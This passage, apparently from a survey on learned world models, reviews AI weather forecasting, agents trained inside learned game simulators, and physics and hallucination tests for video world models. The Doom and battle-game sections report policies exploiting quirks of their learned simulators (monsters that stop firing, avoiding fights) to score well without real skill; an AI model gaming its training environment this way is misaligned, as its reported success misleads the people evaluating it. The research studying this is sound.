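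Lorenz and others doubted that anyone could forecast the weather from past data alone. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take 10^30 years of records. That estimate assumed that forecasters would search the past for a close match to today's weather. Neural networks instead learn a rule for how the weather changes, which also applies to patterns absent from their training data. This precedent is useful when judging arguments that an environment is too complex to learn, because such arguments often assume a particular way of learning it.

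Learned models now beat the leading physics-based models on many measures of average accuracy and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. Google DeepMind published its cyclone model in *Nature* in August 2026. The company's summary of the work, *WeatherNext* (2026), reports that the model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain that would normally take about a decade. The tests covered the path, strength and wind structure of storms from 2023 and 2024. A 15-day forecast takes less than a minute on a TPU, so the team now generates 1,000 possible futures for each storm, up from 50 in 2025.

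In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) independently tested FGN, a DeepMind model of the same type, against the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). FGN forecast location better for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score. On average, it assigned roughly 2.5 times as much probability density to the storm's actual location. But its peak winds tended to be too weak at short and medium range, and the spread of its ensemble did not correctly reflect the uncertainty. These flaws would be serious for training an agent because they affect the odds of the worst outcomes. DeepMind's cyclone model may do better on strength because it also learned from expert records of nearly 5,000 storms.

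### The 2026 hurricane season

*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports results through 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's five-day predictions of storm paths were up to 30% more accurate than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. Its predictions of storm strength were only about as accurate as the official ones, and a method that combines several models and corrects their biases did best. DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell also jumped around early on. Official forecasters give up some accuracy to avoid such jumps, because people plan evacuations around their forecasts.

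Lowry (2026) reports in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that the model was still ahead at predicting storm paths in mid-October, after Hurricane Isaias had struck Florida. Three days before landfall, it had predicted the time to within a few hours. The physics-based ensembles had put landfall too far west and at least a day too late.

One season is a small sample, especially in the Atlantic, where NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts ten named storms and only one hurricane. James Franklin, who compiled the season's scores, and Wallace Hogsett, whose company analysed the Isaias forecasts, co-wrote DeepMind's paper. Their involvement probably matters little, since a storm's position is easy to check. The comparison may understate the model's lead over people working without it, because the Hurricane Center has used the model in its own forecasts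 since 2025, as Meszaros notes in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026).

ECMWF's AI model predicted storm paths well in 2025, but Lowry describes its predictions of storm strength as worse than using historical averages. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues acknowledge in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (2026) that AI models persistently underestimate storm strength. Lowry reports that their correction cut ECMWF's error to a third in tests on the 2025 storms, though so far it applies only to single forecasts, not ensembles.

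### The missing butterfly effect

In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig made tiny changes to the starting conditions of Pangu-Weather, an early learned model. Such changes grow very quickly at first in a physics-based model, but in Pangu-Weather they grew slowly, at the same rate however small they were, so the model was chaotic only in the simpler sense. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that a 2026 follow-up by Selz and Craig found the same failure in newer models, including GenCast, NeuralGCM and Aurora.

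*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that generate ensembles. Differences between forecasts grew realistically at scales of thousands of kilometres. At about 400 km, NeuralGCM started with less than a tenth of the variation in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and its variation did not grow as it should have. The other three models started with about as much variation as ECMWF's ensemble, which was already at its maximum, so the test could not show whether they would amplify a tiny error at that scale. The study also used only one starting date. Its results therefore provide weaker evidence than the follow-up by Selz and Craig.

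Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the problem to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They used a standard artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, and trained 12 networks of identical design on different parts of the data. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables well but lacked the butterfly effect. Those trained on all the variables at short intervals reproduced something like it, but their forecasts were about seven times worse. In the coarsest case, L was about an eighth of its true value. By the formula above, errors in that model take eight times as long to double, so halving the starting error appears to extend the forecast eight times as much as it would in the true system.

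Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. The version that predicts 24 hours at a time makes useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the one-hour version comes much closer to reproducing the butterfly effect but is useful for only 2.0 days. Part of that drop could be ordinary compounding error, because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps to cover the same period.

Amplifying small changes too slowly seems to help a simulator with ordinary forecasting, where the large-scale pattern matters most, but it could be a problem for training an agent. Each action is a small change to the situation, so the simulator could underestimate an action's eventual effects even if its forecasts are excellent.

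### Withholding the strongest storms

Weather archives also let researchers test how models handle events more extreme than any in their training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained 25 copies of the FourCastNet model, five on each of five versions of the record. They tested the copies on Category 5 storms, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023.

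| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Full record | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, but all strong tropical storms kept | About the same |
| All tropical storms of Category 3 and above removed | Far too weak |
| Strong storms removed only from the North Atlantic | Some skill on North Atlantic storms |
| Strong storms removed only from the western Pacific | Some skill on western Pacific storms |

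The copies trained without strong tropical storms almost never predicted anything stronger than the weaker storms in their training data. When a forecast began with a storm that was already stronger than those, they predicted that it would weaken. Their ordinary results did not reveal this failure, because they forecast global weather as well as the other copies did and predicted the storms' paths about as well.

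The results for single ocean basins are more encouraging, because they show that the model can apply what it learned in one place to another, as long as the same processes drive the events in both. The training data still contained storms from outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these didn't help because different processes drive them. A real example of transfer may be the unprecedented rainfall in Dubai in 2024, which GraphCast, another learned model, predicted well. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines that case in detail.

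*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found similar limits without removing any data. The study tested models on heat, cold and wind events from 2018 and 2020 that broke local records from the learned models' training period. These included more than 160,000 heat records in 2020 alone (one large heatwave can break records at many locations). ECMWF's physics-based model was more accurate than the learned models at nearly every forecast length. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, as if their forecasts were softly capped near the old record. Each learned model in the test gave a single forecast. Zhang and colleagues expect ensemble models to have the same difficulty because they train on the same data, but this has not been shown.

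Learned models can sometimes generate events outside the range of their training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a model that generates rainstorms. After training without the most extreme storms, it still generated many in the excluded range of duration and peak rainfall. Predicting that a particular storm is about to intensify is a different task, and a simulator for training an agent would also need to produce extreme storms at the right rate. Still, the result suggests that not all learned models share FourCastNet's failure.

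### Why robots are a harder case

Weather forecasting has much better data than robotics. Reanalysis provides decades of complete records, with wind, pressure and temperature at every point on a global grid. A physics-based model fills the gaps between observations, so learned weather models trained on this data learn a lot of physics from the same kind of system they are compared against. Robot recordings are far scarcer, and cameras don't record forces or friction.

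The atmosphere also has no agent in it, so a weather model never has to predict what would happen if someone chose a different action, and no policy learns to exploit the model's errors.

Many robot tasks last seconds, and a robot can correct small errors as it goes, whereas a forecaster cannot steer a hurricane back onto its predicted path. Chaos is therefore a smaller obstacle for many robot simulators than missing data and the effects of the robot's own actions.

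## Experiments in video games, where the true environment is available

A video game is a program, so researchers can run the real game beside a learned world model. They can start both from the same saved state, send both the same key presses, and see exactly where the model's predictions go wrong. They can also train a policy in the world model and run it thousands of times in the real game. They can then compare the policy's real return, J(π), with the return the world model predicted, Ĵ(π), a comparison few robotics teams have made.

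The real game can also serve as a perfect world model. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) tested an agent that learns the rules of unfamiliar games while playing them. Replacing the agent's learned model with the real rules, with everything else unchanged, roughly tripled its score on one measure. Errors in the model therefore held the agent back considerably, but it had other weaknesses too.

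### Doom

Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) used a scenario from the shooting game Doom in which the agent must dodge shots from monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average of 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 attempts by a random policy. From these, one network learned to compress each frame into a code of 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next code and whether the agent would die. They then trained a policy with only 1,088 parameters entirely inside this learned model.

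In early experiments, the policy learned to move in ways that stopped the model's monsters from firing or made their fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in Doom itself. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case and says that such an agent "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network".

Ha and Schmidhuber made exploitation harder by raising the temperature τ, a setting that controls how random the model's predictions are. They trained a policy at each of five temperatures and ran each policy 100 times in the real game.

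| Temperature τ | Average score in the model | Average score in Doom | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

A random policy scores 210 in Doom, so the two policies that looked nearly perfect in the model had learned nothing useful for the real game. At τ = 0.10 the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the policy did, so it didn't need a trick to stop them. At τ = 1.15 the model was harder than the real game, and the policy trained in it beat the public leaderboard's best score of 820.

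This was an important result, but the extra randomness is a crude remedy. Too much of it makes the model too hard to learn from, and researchers can't determine the right amount from the model alone. The policy that scored highest in its own model was the worst of the five in the actual game, so Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best setting only by testing the policies in Doom.

### Dreamer 3 and DIAMOND

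Random play covers one room of Doom well enough, but in harder games an agent reaches most situations only after it has learned to play. Later systems therefore alternate between playing the real game and playing inside the learned model, as Sutton's Dyna did.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to more than 150 tasks with the same settings. Its system, Dreamer 3, was the first to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human recordings or a designed series of easier lessons. Every trained agent found diamonds within 100 million steps in the real game. The imagined rollouts lasted only 16 steps each, so the world model helped the agents learn more from real experience but did not replace it. Dreamer 3 also had simplified commands for crafting.

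DIAMOND, a system that Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Diffusion for World Modeling*, generates game frames by diffusion. They tested it on 26 Atari games, with 100,000 actions (about two hours of play) in each real game. The standard score is

(agent − random) / (human − random),

so random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. DIAMOND averaged 1.46, a record at the time for agents trained entirely in a world model. But it beat the human score in only 11 of the 26 games, and a few very high results, such as 7.2 in Boxing, pull the average up. Without the top and bottom quarters of the results, the average is 0.64.

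DIAMOND's comparison with IRIS, an earlier world model, suggests that small visual errors can hinder an agent's learning. In Asterix, IRIS sometimes turned an enemy into a reward for one frame and then back again. This changes only a few pixels, but it makes it hard for an agent to learn to collect rewards and avoid enemies. DIAMOND kept the two distinct, and its agent scored 3,699 in the real game, compared with 854 for the agent trained in IRIS. Alonso and colleagues attribute such gains to the world model, since the agents themselves were similar.

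A larger model, trained on 87 hours of people playing one map of the shooting game Counter-Strike, stayed stable for hundreds of steps but drifted in places that players rarely visited. When a player walked up to a wall, the model could generate a different weapon or part of the map. It also let players jump again in mid-air, which does nothing in the real game. Players seldom try this, so the recordings contained few examples of it failing. Nobody trained an agent in this model, but reinforcement learning would probably have found the extra jump.

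*Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that reached about 70% of the maximum reward in Craftax-classic, a two-dimensional survival game, after a million steps in the real game.

### Dreamer 4 in Minecraft

Dreamer 4, whose design the third section describes, learned without playing the real game. Hafner and colleagues trained it only on the 2,541 hours of recorded human play, then tested it in the real game for 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes each. Every episode began in a new random world with an empty inventory, and the agent saw only the screen and acted through mouse and keyboard.

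To reach a diamond, a player has to make a series of tools, each of which depends on the one before. The table shows how often four agents reached some of the milestones. All four learned from the same recordings and received the same kind of task prompts.

| Milestone | Copying players, from scratch | Copying players, from a vision-language model | Dreamer 4 before imagined practice | Dreamer 4 after imagined practice |
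|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden pickaxe | 86.5% | 94.1% | 97.3% | 96.6% |
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8% | 76.7% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ingot | 4.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6% | 11.2% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

The last two columns isolate the effect of practising in the simulator, so they are more relevant here than the headline comparison of 29% against 11% for the iron pickaxe. Imagined practice barely changed the success rates for the easy milestones but raised the iron pickaxe rate by 12 percentage points. In successful episodes, it also cut the average time to an iron pickaxe from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. Practising in the model therefore made the policy better at the real game than copying alone did, even though the model had never received a correction from that game.

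Building the policy on the world model's network contributed more of the gain than imagined practice did. Before any imagined practice, this policy already made an iron pickaxe 16.9% of the time, against 0.6% for a policy trained from scratch to copy the same players. In learning to predict the video, the network apparently learned a lot about the game that was useful for choosing actions. Without the task prompts, the agent built on the world model got an iron pickaxe in only 0.1% of episodes, so much of the long-range planning came from a human-written list of goals.

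Seven diamonds in 1,000 episodes are too few to estimate the rate precisely, though a result of seven against zero would rarely occur by chance. The results show that practice in the world model transferred to Minecraft. Hafner and colleagues do not report how well the model predicted the policy's performance there, so it is unclear how much the model overestimated the policy.

AI can do better than 0.7% in Minecraft. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four agents that got diamonds within two hours and finished the game by defeating its final dragon, after 27 hours and 605 deaths. The agents wrote programs that read the game's state directly and gave commands such as walking to a given point, and they learned from their failures in the real game. Their success shows that an agent may not need a learned simulator when failure in the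 real environment is acceptable, but it provides little evidence about world models.

### People playing inside the model

Hafner and colleagues also had a human player attempt 16 tasks inside several learned models of Minecraft, such as digging a pit, riding a boat and using a furnace. This tests whether a model responds to the player's actions, including ones that nobody took at that moment in a recording.

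The player could complete 14 tasks in Dreamer 4's model and 5 in the large version of Oasis, the best earlier model. The player could complete none in Lucid, another earlier model. Oasis could simulate short tasks such as opening a door or placing a torch, but it failed at building. After the player placed a few blocks, it generated large structures the player had never built. Hafner and colleagues call this "autocompletion".

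The likely cause is the same as in the first section's example of the well-aligned gripper. In recordings, a player who places three blocks in a row usually goes on to finish a wall. A model can predict most of that video from the first blocks alone, without learning that the wall grows only when the player adds to it. A policy trained in this model would get a finished wall for placing three blocks, so it wouldn't learn to place the rest.

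Dreamer 4's model can use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, though this is longer than the 0.8 to 1.6 seconds of earlier models. Items in the inventory are sometimes unclear or change over time, which may matter for training because crafting depends on what the agent is carrying. The test was also fairly easy for the model, because the player was trying to complete the tasks rather than find the model's mistakes, as reinforcement learning tends to do.

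### Learning the controls from a few labelled hours

Most video on the internet comes without a record of anyone's actions. To find out how much video with recorded actions a world model needs, Hafner and colleagues trained versions of Dreamer 4's model on all 2,541 hours of Minecraft video but supplied the mouse and keyboard actions for only some of those hours. Each version predicted 16 frames (0.8 seconds) of new recordings, given the actions. The researchers scored the predictions on a scale where 0% is the score of a model trained without actions and 100% is the score of one trained with all of them.

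They used two measures of image similarity. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(P² / MSE),

where P is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the average squared difference between predicted and real pixels. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. With 10 hours of actions, the model got 53% of the possible gain in PSNR and 75% of the gain in SSIM. With 100 hours, about 4% of the total, it got 85% and 100%.

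In a second experiment, the model was trained with actions only for the Overworld, Minecraft's ordinary landscape of forests, deserts and oceans. The training video from the game's two other regions, the Nether and the End, had no action labels. These regions have different blocks and scenery, but the model achieved 76% of the gain in PSNR and 80% of the gain in SSIM there.

This is good evidence that a model can learn what happens in the world from unlabelled video and learn the controls from a small labelled set, which was the second section's reply to the circularity objection. But all the video came from the same game and showed the same body from the same viewpoint. A robot learning from videos of people would have to handle much larger differences in setting, body and viewpoint.

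The two measures also miss a lot of what an agent needs:

- They average over the image, which causes the same problem as in the block-pushing test in the first section. A digit in the inventory might cover 100 of the frame's 230,400 pixels, so a model could score well by learning how the camera turns and still get the results of crafting wrong. IRIS's error in Asterix would barely register either.
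- They compare each prediction with the one future that happened. If a zombie could equally well step left or right, a model that predicts the wrong side loses points for a perfectly good prediction.
- They covered only 0.8 seconds, too short for much compounding error or for anything to leave the model's memory.

A stronger test would be to train a policy in the model that was given 100 hours of actions and count the iron pickaxes it makes in the real game. Hafner and colleagues didn't do this, so their experiment shows only that the model's responses to actions look right, not that the model is good enough to train on.

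### A ten-hero battle game

*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) reports the most informative newer experiment. The game is a battle arena in which two teams of five heroes fight over towers, with 206 units in all. The world model works with the units' positions, health and other properties instead of images. It learned movement and combat from recordings but follows hand-written rules for when new units appear. The policy trained in imagined episodes of 1,400 steps, far longer than the 16 steps Dreamer 3 uses, and then played the real game against its built-in neural network opponent.

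A policy trained only in the model won no real games. With longer episodes and a reward adjusted to correct for the model's known biases, the policy won 34% of its games from the stronger side of the map, but further training made it worse. In repeated runs, wins rose to about 30 in 60 games and then fell to between 0 and 8 within a few updates. The policy was learning to avoid fights, which worked in the model but not in the real game.

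Nothing Kieto measured inside the model revealed the collapse. Imagined reward, imagined deaths and the randomness of the policy correlated only weakly with real wins (at most 0.37, ignoring the sign), while kills and deaths in the real game had correlations above 0.8 with real wins. The collapse is an example of model exploitation, described in the fourth section, that only tests in the real environment could detect.

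Kieto fixed most of the problem by repeatedly retraining the world model on the policy's latest real games and penalizing the policy for moving away from the version with the best real results so far. The win rate rose to 70% in 600 new games. The policy never won from the weaker side, but neither did the built-in network when it played itself. The stronger side won all of those games, in less than half the time.

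The retraining helped because it reduced the original model's errors on the new policy's games. The original model predicted about the right number of fallen towers on data like its training data, but 79% too many on the new policy's games. Retraining cut this excess to 16%. To isolate the effect, Kieto froze both versions of the model and trained the same starting policy in each. The policy trained in the retrained model won 58% of games, compared with 49% for the policy trained in the original. This is direct evidence that a model's errors on recordings can be a poor guide to its errors under a new policy.

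Even the retrained model was much better at some parts of the game than at others, and the policy's style of play was similarly uneven.

| | Events in the retrained model, relative to the real game | Policy trained in a model | Built-in network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towers | 1.06 times as many fall | Destroys 10.0 per game | Destroys 6.2 per game |
| Deaths | 0.42 times as many | 3.3 deaths per kill | 0.8 deaths per kill |
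| Stuns | 0.17 times as many | Precede 7% of kills | Precede 26% of kills |

Kieto thinks that a policy learns only the skills its simulator can represent, but acknowledges that nobody has tested this by, for example, improving the model's stuns and seeing whether the policy starts to use them. The policy also played in much the same style before the retraining.

The whole project used about 46,000 real games, mostly to choose between versions of the policy. This was roughly one real step for every 2.5 imagined ones. The experiment shows that long imagined rollouts can produce a working policy, but it doesn't show that they save much real experience.

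### Why games may be easier than robots

These games are hard to model in some ways. Every Minecraft world is different, and finding a diamond takes thousands of actions. But a game's rules are fixed, so the same pickaxe breaks the same type of block in the same time on every computer. Physical robots face more variation, because their gripper pads wear down and even objects of the same kind, such as lemons, differ slightly.

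Game data is also cheap. *PlayGen2* (2026) trained a model of Doom on about 500 hours of play generated by a simple scripted player. At the Chinese prices quoted in the second section, 500 hours of robot teleoperation would cost 250,000 to 500,000 yuan. The game software also records exactly which keys it responded to and when a player completed a task. Dreamer 4's rewards came from these records of completed tasks. A robot's log contains the commands, but the arm may lag or stall instead of following them exactly. A person or a reward model also has to judge whether the lemon ended up in the bowl.

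Skills don't always carry over, even between similar games. *GameWAM* (2026) took a model trained to play Minecraft and ran it unchanged in VoxeLibre, another block-based game. The model chopped down a tree in 85% of attempts but killed a cow in only 10%, with 20 attempts at each task.

*WorldArena 2.0* (2026) applied the same experimental design to robot tasks, testing seven learned simulators and treating a hand-built simulator as the true environment. On a bell-pressing task, a policy trained in the best learned simulator succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 44% after supervised fine-tuning alone. Policies trained directly in the hand-built simulator did better still. This suggests that the benefit isn't limited to games, although the hand-built simulator, like a game, has fixed rules and exact records.

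The biggest advantage of games may be how easily developers can check their work. Ha and Schmidhuber used the real game to find the right temperature, and Kieto used about 38,000 real games to select policies. Dreamer 4 trained without playing the real game, but its developers could still run 1,000 hour-long tests of the finished agent. Those tests would take six weeks of continuous work on a single robot arm.

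## Direct tests of physics, memory and response to actions

Researchers can compare a learned simulation of a game with the game itself, but they have no equivalent program for the physical world. They can still test a simulator without training an agent in it, for example by inventing a small world with known laws or by filming real experiments and comparing the footage with the simulator's output. These tests need fewer resources than training a policy and show more clearly which part of a model is failing. A good result still doesn't show that the model would be reliable enough for reinforcement learning.

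### Simple motion inside and outside the training range

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues built a two-dimensional world of coloured balls, so they knew the correct continuation of every video. The balls rolled at constant speed, collided without losing energy, or fell in an arc. The team trained video diffusion models from scratch on 30,000 to 3 million clips, gave each model three frames and had it generate the rest. Software located the balls in the generated frames and compared their velocities with the true ones.

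For a ball rolling at constant speed, the best-trained model had an average velocity error of 0.012 when the ball's size and speed were within the training range, which is almost perfect because the measuring software alone has an error of 0.010. Outside the training range, the same model's error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More data and larger models reduced the error inside the range but not reliably outside it. A mid-sized model's error outside the range fell from 0.433 to 0.328 with ten times as much data, then rose to 0.358 with a hundred times as much.

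The models seemed to copy the nearest training example instead of applying a physical law. After training on fast balls that moved in both directions, a model could show a slow ball reversing direction. After training on red balls and blue squares, it could turn a red square into a ball. Colour influenced the match most, followed by size, speed and shape.

Kang and colleagues also tested familiar objects in new combinations, which is closer to what a robot encounters in a kitchen. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight types of object, such as jars and bars, giving 70 possible combinations. After training on 6 combinations, the model produced implausible videos for 67% of the scenes with unseen combinations. After training on 60 combinations, with ten times as many videos, the figure was 10%.

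### Generated videos against filmed experiments

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark that uses videos of real experiments, such as a rubber duck interrupting a chain of falling dominoes or a kettlebell dropping onto a pillow. The team filmed 66 experiments twice each from three angles, producing 396 eight-second videos. A model receives the first three seconds of a video, or only the last frame of that clip, usually with a text description, and generates the next five seconds.

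Three of the four measures compare where, when and how much the pixels change. The simplest is the overlap

|M_real ∩ M_gen| / |M_real ∪ M_gen|,

where M_real and M_gen are the areas in which something moves in the real and generated videos. The fourth is the average squared difference between pixels. Because dominoes never fall in exactly the same way twice, the difference between the two real takes defines a score of 100%. The best of the models tested in January 2025 scored 29.5%, and the models whose videos looked most realistic did not do better on physics.

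Some of those failures were the benchmark's fault. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found unclear or incorrect descriptions for 69 of the 198 test videos, and movement unrelated to the experiment in 59. They corrected both and now score each video separately:

s = ¼ [min(1, r_MSE / v_MSE) + Σ min(1, v_M / r_M)].

Here v compares the generated video with the real one, r compares the two real takes, and the sum covers the three movement measures. A generated video with half the real takes' value on each movement measure and four times their pixel error scores (1.5 + 0.25)/4, or 44%.

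The corrections considerably changed the ranking of six models. Sora 2, OpenAI's video model, gained the most from better prompts, largely because it stopped moving the camera. It did notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025, so scores for models that run on a company's servers may not stay valid.

*K2V* (O'Mahony, Olmeda Reino and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest scores on the corrected benchmark. These scores are not comparable with the 29.5% from 2025.

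| Model, given one frame and a description | Physics-IQ Verified score |
|---|---|
| K2V, using Wan2.2-14B | 55.0 |
| FLUX 3 (large) | 51.1 |
| Odyssey 3 Pro | 50.0 |
| Cosmos3-Super | 42.7 |
| Wan2.2-14B alone | 32.2 |
| Sora 2 | 26.5 |

K2V adds planning to an existing video model without retraining it. A language model plans how the scene should develop, an image editor produces frames for a few key moments, and the video model, Wan2.2, fills in the motion between them. This added nearly 23 points to Wan2.2's score, which means that much of the missing knowledge about what should happen was already available in language models. However, the method kept a visibly unbalanced stack of blocks standing in one scene, and rolling balls sometimes curve between key frames.

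K2V is a poor fit for training agents because it plans all five seconds of a clip in advance, and an agent's next action could make the plan wrong. Generating one clip also takes about 32 minutes with the larger Wan2.2. Physics-IQ measures whether a model can continue a scene that nobody interferes with, so a high score doesn't show that the model would respond correctly to a robot's commands.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

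A model can also predict well without having learned the underlying law. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. The model predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

The team then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, using a small share of the true forces as examples. This should be easy for a model that has learned Newton's law,

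F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The transformer's force predictions were poor. Software that searches for a formula to fit them found a different one for each of five groups of solar systems, and none was right. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't even depend on distance. When a model received the true masses, positions and velocities as input, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

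In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the experiment's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with unrelated starting codes, so the transformer had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not calculate gravity. Liu and colleagues used the coordinates themselves instead of bins and, as in Dreamer 4, added noise to the inputs during training.

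They also varied how many past positions a model could use. Newton's laws need only two:

r_{t+1} ≈ 2r_t − r_{t−1} − GM r_t Δt² / |r_t|³,

where r_t is the planet's position relative to the star, Δt is the time between positions, G is the gravitational constant and M is the star's mass. When a model could use only two positions, the researchers could read the force from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999). With 100 positions, they could read it less well (about 0.9), but they could recover the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998). The second model had found something like Kepler's description of orbits, and it predicted long stretches of an orbit more accurately.

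This is a good answer to the suggestion that the original transformer had learned only nonsense, but finding the force in a network's activity doesn't show that the network would use it in a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues tested. Liu and colleagues also kept the star's mass fixed, so their models never had to learn how force depends on mass.

The difference between the two descriptions matters for an agent. If a spacecraft fires its engine, a force-based model can add the engine's push to the force of gravity, but a model that continues an ellipse has no obvious way to include it. Liu and colleagues expect force-based models to generalise better to unfamiliar situations, but they have not tested this.

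### Misread scenes, ignored actions and diverging scenes

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) is the most detailed study of how action-controlled models fail. Hansen and Wang assembled 65,600 trajectories, or 427 hours of video, from 210 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation, walking, mazes and Atari games. The recordings contain expert play, random actions, deliberately disturbed expert actions and human play. They trained a 350-million-parameter version of Dreamer 4 on 200 of the tasks and kept 10 for testing. Every task has a working simulator, so they could compare the model's predictions with the simulator's results.

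They distinguish three kinds of hallucination:

| Hallucination | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Misread scene | The model reconstructs an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from its training data | Encode and decode a real image, then compare it with the original |
| Ignored action | The video looks plausible but hardly changes when the action does | Swap in actions from other clips and see whether the prediction error rises by at least 10% |
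| Diverging scene | In Pong, the ball jumps back into play after a point | Check whether the predicted video is less accurate than simply repeating the last real frame |

A misread scene is already wrong before the model predicts anything, and every later step builds on the mistake.

### Warning signals

Hansen and Wang propose three signals that need neither labels nor extra training. Let ẑ be the model's prediction of the next latent state.

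- The round-trip residual is u_r = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖. The software turns the predicted code into an image and encodes that image again. A large change suggests that the code doesn't represent a scene the tokenizer can handle.
- Flow instability, u_f, measures how much the model's estimate of the finished code changes from one denoising pass to the next, averaged over the second half of the passes.
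- Inter-seed variance, u_s, measures how much the predictions differ when the software starts from different random noise but keeps the history and action the same.

Busy scenes raise all three signals, so Hansen and Wang divide each one by m, the typical change in the latent state from one frame to the next. On 9,000 held-out clips of 24 frames, each adjusted signal correlated at about −0.80 with the accuracy of the predicted video.

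They also tested how well the signals identified tasks with ignored actions or diverging scenes. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a task with the problem gets a higher warning score than a task without it. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Signal | Ignored action | Diverging scene |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
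| Inter-seed variance | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Number of training frames for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

The signals work well, but for diverging scenes they are barely better than measuring how much the scene moves. They help more when the model ignores an action, which is harder to notice if the video looks plausible.

Inter-seed variance may also flag a correct model as faulty. If a lemon really slips 30% of the time, a correct model will produce different outcomes from different noise. The variance can also stay low when the model is wrong, just as several models trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

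*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) locates errors within the image. It trains a separate network on real transitions with added noise to move a corrupted code back towards a valid next state. A large correction signals that the prediction may be wrong, and the corrections for individual patches show where. In two simple navigation environments, the method detected hallucinations with an AUROC of up to 0.80. In long rollouts, the fifth of the patches it flagged most strongly contained over 80% of the error. Because the detector doesn't use the action, it can miss a result that is possible but doesn't follow from what the agent did.

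### Thin data and adaptation to new tasks

Hansen and Wang argue that hallucination comes mainly from poor data coverage. In four tasks, they mapped the positions in the recordings and the places where the round-trip residual was high. High residuals, a warning sign of hallucination, were concentrated where data were thin, especially at the edges of the area the recordings covered. The total number of frames for a task predicted failure poorly, which suggests that the spread of the data matters more than the amount.

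They then continued training on the same recordings but made every task equally likely to appear, because the 20 largest tasks had supplied 26% of the training frames and the 20 smallest only 0.7%. Rebalancing the data for the tokenizer alone improved predicted video by 0.42 decibels (the PSNR scale from the previous section). Rebalancing it for the dynamics model too raised the gain to 0.88 decibels and made the model more sensitive to actions.

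For each of the 10 unfamiliar tasks, the team used several methods to collect 50 trajectories from the task's own simulator, not from physical robots, and trained the model further on them. In the curiosity method, the model simulated several possible courses of action, and the agent carried out the one with the highest warning signal. The team then used each model to plan actions. The video column compares the model's predictions with repeating the last real frame, so a negative number means the model did worse than a still picture.

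| Added data for each new task | Video accuracy (dB) | Task score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.52 | 0.276 |
| 50 trajectories without any action | +0.66 | 0.163 |
| 50 with random actions | +2.66 | 0.228 |
| 50 chosen by curiosity | +3.00 | 0.325 |
| 50 from an expert policy | +2.84 | 0.362 |
| 50 from human play | +3.89 | 0.362 |
| All of these combined | +4.02 | 0.390 |

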